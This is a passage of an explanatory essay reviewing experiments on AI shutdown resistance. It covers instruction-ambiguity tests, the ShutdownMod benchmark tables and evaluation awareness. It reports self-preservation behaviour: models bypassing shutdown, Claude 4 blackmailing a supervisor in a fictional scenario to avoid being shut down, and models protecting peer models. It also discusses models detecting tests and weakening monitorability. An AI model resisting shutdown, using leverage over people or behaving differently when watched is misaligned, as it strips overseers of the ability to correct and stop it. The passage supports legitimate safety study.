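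Nobody had told these models to put the shutdown first. When the prompt told them to allow it, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt added that they should allow it even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent. An instruction to give shutdown priority over everything else reduced it to 2 per cent.

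Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a catastrophic danger because it comes from one harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite a plain instruction came from one model. That is a fair objection to a prediction of catastrophe, but engineers would still want an off-switch that works without a perfectly worded instruction.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why models resist shutdown. They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured compliance more strictly than Schlatter did, counting the model as non-compliant if it did anything other than proceed directly and allow the shutdown. Handing in its answers early, for example, counted as a failure.

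| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appears | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Under the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, in 500 runs each. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, later published a small replication with o4-mini. The model bypassed shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs when the prompt asked it to allow shutdown, and in none of 100 with DeepMind's wording. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3 per cent, so these results don't rule out rare failures. Google DeepMind does not claim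 that its wording would work elsewhere.

### What the instructions changed

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models' instructions conflicted and that it was unclear which took priority. If the models had valued survival for its own sake, they should have resisted when threatened with replacement. Schlatter's team doesn't disagree, and never claimed to have found a survival drive. The title of their paper mentions the unfinished task.

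Evidence against a survival drive isn't evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require one. Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown only because it has coffee to deliver. After the delivery, it has no reason to resist, like Gemini after submitting its answers. If its designers ranked obedience above coffee, it would obey, like Gemini under the clearer instructions. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a system that reasons like the coffee robot from one that is trying to follow confusing orders.

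A commenter on the post similarly argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence and merely gave more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that he thought the experiment fitted a narrow version of the argument, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task. He thought it gave no additional evidence for the general version, in which training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing.

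The commenter didn't think the distinction mattered much, because a model that gets a new goal in each conversation and works out each time that staying on would help will resist shutdown in all of them, even without a lasting drive. The researcher thought it mattered a great deal, because if people can set a model's goals in plain language, they can also set limits and put those limits first, which would make the worst outcomes much easier to avoid. Both agreed that a patch for one situation won't cover every other situation, but they disagreed about whether a general instruction to respect people's intentions could. Further experiments could help answer that question.

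These rates show that the question "Will it interfere when told to stop?" can be answered, and that the answer depends on the model and the wording. They don't show that the theorems explain the behaviour. The power-seeking theorems are about agents with unknown goals, but here the prompt supplied the goal. Thornley's First Theorem would apply if the models met its conditions, but nobody checked whether they did.

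The models' reasoning suggests another explanation. In 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. When Gemini had been instructed in advance to comply, it failed much less often, but the share of failures with this reasoning rose to 89 per cent. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. Most players would assume that the puzzle was to get the key without ending the game.

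### Blackmail and loyalty

The behaviour in an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out that models in these experiments resisted even when nobody had given them a specific goal, and explicit instructions not to cause harm didn't eliminate the behaviour.

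This is evidence against the idea that confusing instructions explain every case. It doesn't establish a general drive to survive, because the emails also form a familiar kind of story, and a model trained on human writing has learned how such stories usually go. Amodei worries that models might learn to rebel from fiction about rebellious machines, and that explanation fits this case at least as well as any theorem about utility.

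Imitation may also explain why some models protect other models, which instrumental reasoning doesn't obviously predict. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned from human data either the human tendency to protect others or a general aversion to harming other agents. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has no instrumental reason to save another robot unless that robot helps it get the coffee. If a model protects itself and its peers because people do, we can't predict when it will do so by counting the outcomes that survival makes available.

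### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested newer models in less dramatic conditions. They took records of AI agents doing software work, inserted a request to stop, and observed how a model responded. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a signature to see whether a request came from their operator.

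With this check available, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with real developers. The team also ran the first two sets without the signature check, and hid false shutdown requests in the data that the models read. The results for the command-line tasks were as follows:

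| Model | Failed to comply, check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

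The last two columns make "resistance" harder to interpret. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it had no way to check them, but it also ignored almost all the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. An agent that stops whenever it reads a request to stop is easy to shut down, but a false request can also be used to sabotage it.

Doubt about the sender can't explain all the failures. In the developer conversations, about 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another, it treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to work faster. Across the three sets, between 12 and 26 per cent of failures came with an explanation that put the task first. A message that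 the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three sets, as one would expect if unfinished work were a large part of the cause.

The stated reasons are limited as evidence. The models gave no reason for about half of their failures on the programming tasks, and a stated reason may not be the one that produced the behaviour. The timing of the failures is also inconclusive. On the programming tasks, failures became more common towards the end, where models more often wrote that they were nearly finished. On the command-line tasks, failures peaked in the middle, and Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 per cent near the start to 2.9 per cent near the end, mostly because it treated the requests as less suspicious.

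These low rates also cover only half of the shutdown problem, because *ShutdownMod* tests whether a model obeys a request that has already arrived. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The tests also use goals from the prompt or the conversation, so they can't show what a model would do to pursue a goal it had acquired in training, which is the case Krakovna and Kramar's proof addresses.

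### When models suspect a test

These experiments are less informative if models can detect that they are being tested. Suspicion could raise or lower the measured rate of resistance. A model disposed to avoid shutdown might comply in a suspected test and resist a real threat, while a model that treated the test as an escape room might resist there and comply in ordinary use. We therefore can't correct the measured rate by simply raising it.

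One remedy is to make the tests look more like real work. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for the programming tasks and 0.98 for the command-line tasks. The developer conversations averaged 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 with it. Genuine transcripts from ordinary use, in a separate collection, averaged 0.81, so by this measure the conversations looked no more like tests than real use. But the model under test may detect different cues than the two models that made the estimates.

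Another remedy is to read a model's reasoning to see how it interprets its situation, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with Gemini, but this may be getting harder. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening in the models it tests before release. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. If a future model resists shutdown and its written reasoning no longer shows why, researchers will have to find the cause by changing the situation, much as one would move the switch to see whether the robot parks in front of it again.
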